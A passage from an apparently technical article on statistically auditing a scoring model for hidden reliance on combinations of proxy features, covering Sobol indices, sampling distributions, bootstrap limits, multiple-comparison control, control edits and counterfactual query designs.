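Social scientists face this choice in conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles with randomly varied attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the usual measure of an attribute's effect as an average over the joint distribution of the other attributes. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) point out in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that the result depends critically on that distribution. Most experiments give every profile equal weight. In the hiring score, the first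 proxy adds an average of 0.25 points under equal weights but only 0.01 at natural rates. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) recommends checking how much the indices move when the distribution changes. Reporting the proxy group's index under only one of the two distributions would mislead.

The auditor should therefore report the rule and its frequency separately. To get the frequency, the auditor has to count real applicants, because multiplying the three rates assumes the proxies are independent. That assumption gives about 10 applicants in 10,000 with all three, but the number could be as high as 1,000 if the same people tend to have all of them. The auditor should also count how many of these applicants would have had a different outcome without the extra point.

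Long conjunctions are hard to detect even when a fair coin sets each proxy. Only one invented applicant in 1,024 has a given combination of ten proxies, so an AND of ten is about as hard to detect this way as an AND of three at natural rates.

### Random error and many comparisons

The auditor can bootstrap a confidence interval for an index by resampling the rows of the tables many times and recomputing the index each time. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) use 1,000 resamples in *sensobol*, a software package for Sobol indices. The bootstrap fails when no row shows a change, because every resample then gives zero. The auditor can still calculate a limit in that case. If redrawing a proxy never changes the score in 2,000 rows, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of such redraws change it.

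Puy and colleagues also compute the indices of a dummy input that has no effect on the model, and treat only inputs that clearly exceed it as influential. In their example, one of the eight inputs had a total index of 3.5% but did not pass this test. If a model's answers vary when the same input is repeated, the auditor can create a similar benchmark by scoring the same 2,000 applicants again. Half the average squared difference between the two scores is the variance due to noise, which the auditor can subtract before computing each total index. Roy and colleagues instead queried each résumé 20 times, which would increase this audit to 800,000 queries.

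Small errors in the estimated indices add up when there are many features. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) estimated first-order indices for 1,000 inputs from 1,000 samples. The estimates summed to 4.37, although the true sum was 0.35. Dropping estimates below a threshold reduced the sum to 0.18, about half the true value, so this probably removed some real effects along with the errors.

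False alarms multiply in the same way. If the auditor runs independent tests at the 5% level on 15 proxies that have no effect, there is a 54% chance that at least one will appear significant. Testing 455 triples at that level would produce about 23 false alarms. For their 36 comparisons, Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported findings.

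That procedure needs valid p-values, which can be hard to get for interactions. In *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried it with p-values from shuffled data on ten simulated problems, and it did not keep false discoveries at the 20% target. Their alternative, Diamond, adds an artificial copy of each feature as a benchmark, but the model has to be trained with the copies, so Diamond can't audit a finished model. They were also looking for interactions in the data behind a model, which is harder than testing only the model on inputs the auditor chooses.

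Testing in stages creates a different error. In *Valid F-screening in linear regression*, McGough, Witten and Kessler (2025) study the practice of testing individual effects only after a group test is significant. The ordinary p-values for the individual effects are then too small, because the analyst would not have computed them if the data had looked less promising. Corrections for multiple comparisons don't fix this. One remedy is to use separate data for each stage, which is easy for an auditor who can invent applicants. In the audit above, the second step reuses applicants from the first, so its results are useful only for screening. The conclusion should be based on the last step, which uses 500 new applicants.

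The auditor can also check the whole calculation, without new queries, by planting a conjunction in the recorded scores. They choose three proxies with no effect, add a small bonus to the score of every applicant who has all three, and recompute the indices from the first two steps. They can then reduce the bonus until the indices no longer reveal it, to find the smallest conjunction effect the audit could have detected.

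### Features without a clean switch

A postcode is easy to change, but the background of a photograph is not. Pasting a cow onto a beach also changes the edges and lighting, which may affect the classifier's output. Rewriting a cover letter in a more formal style may drop a qualification. In both cases, the index measures the effect of any unintended changes along with the effect of the feature.

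A control edit can separate the effect of the background or style from the effect of editing. The auditor can cut out the cow and paste it onto another field, or rewrite the letter in the style it already has. Any change in the output then comes from the editing. Switching the background or style must change the output more than the control edit did to be evidence of its effect. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the audit should also check that the rewritten letters contain the same qualifications.

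Some features can't be changed in isolation. For example, nobody knows how to edit a brain scan so that only the traces of the patient's sex change. Achara and colleagues instead train two comparison models, one on balanced data and one to predict sex, and test whether the audited model relies on the same image regions as the sex predictor. This method requires the training data and the model's attribution maps. It provides correlational evidence about one attribute, so it can't show that several cues matter only in combination.

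### When a simpler check is enough

Comparing accuracy across subgroups needs no invented inputs. It works well if the auditor already suspects a few features, has many labelled cases for every combination, and expects the shortcut to cause errors. With three proxies at natural rates, the auditor would need about 100,000 applicants to find 100 who have all of them. If the labels record past hiring decisions that favoured the same combination, the model will look accurate for the people it wrongly favours. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) add in *ShortcutProbe* that labelling the subgroups is costly and misses subtle cues, such as a dependence on particular pixels.

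Direct counterfactual edits are better when the auditor has a specific suspicion. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* compared candidates who had the same education, employment history, age and gender and differed only in name. If the auditor suspects a conjunction of three proxies, they can skip to the last step of the audit and score 50 applicants under all eight settings, which takes 400 queries.

Edits can also screen all 15 proxies. Woods and Lewis describe a design that starts with every feature off and switches each one on in turn, then starts with every feature on and switches each one off. With the intended cues fixed, this takes only 32 queries and finds all three proxies in the hiring score, because switching off any of them removes the extra point. Unlike random draws, though, the design depends on how the features are coded. It works this well only because the example codes every rewarded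 value as "on", and a real auditor wouldn't know which values are rewarded. If one of the three proxies had the opposite coding, the design would detect only that one. It could miss a conjunction of four or more proxies entirely.

With only 15 proxies, the auditor could also query all 32,768 combinations for one applicant, which takes fewer queries than the staged audit. The result would be exact for a model without noise, but it would hold only for that applicant's values of the intended cues. With 30 proxies, this approach would take more than a billion queries, compared with 70,000 for the staged audit.
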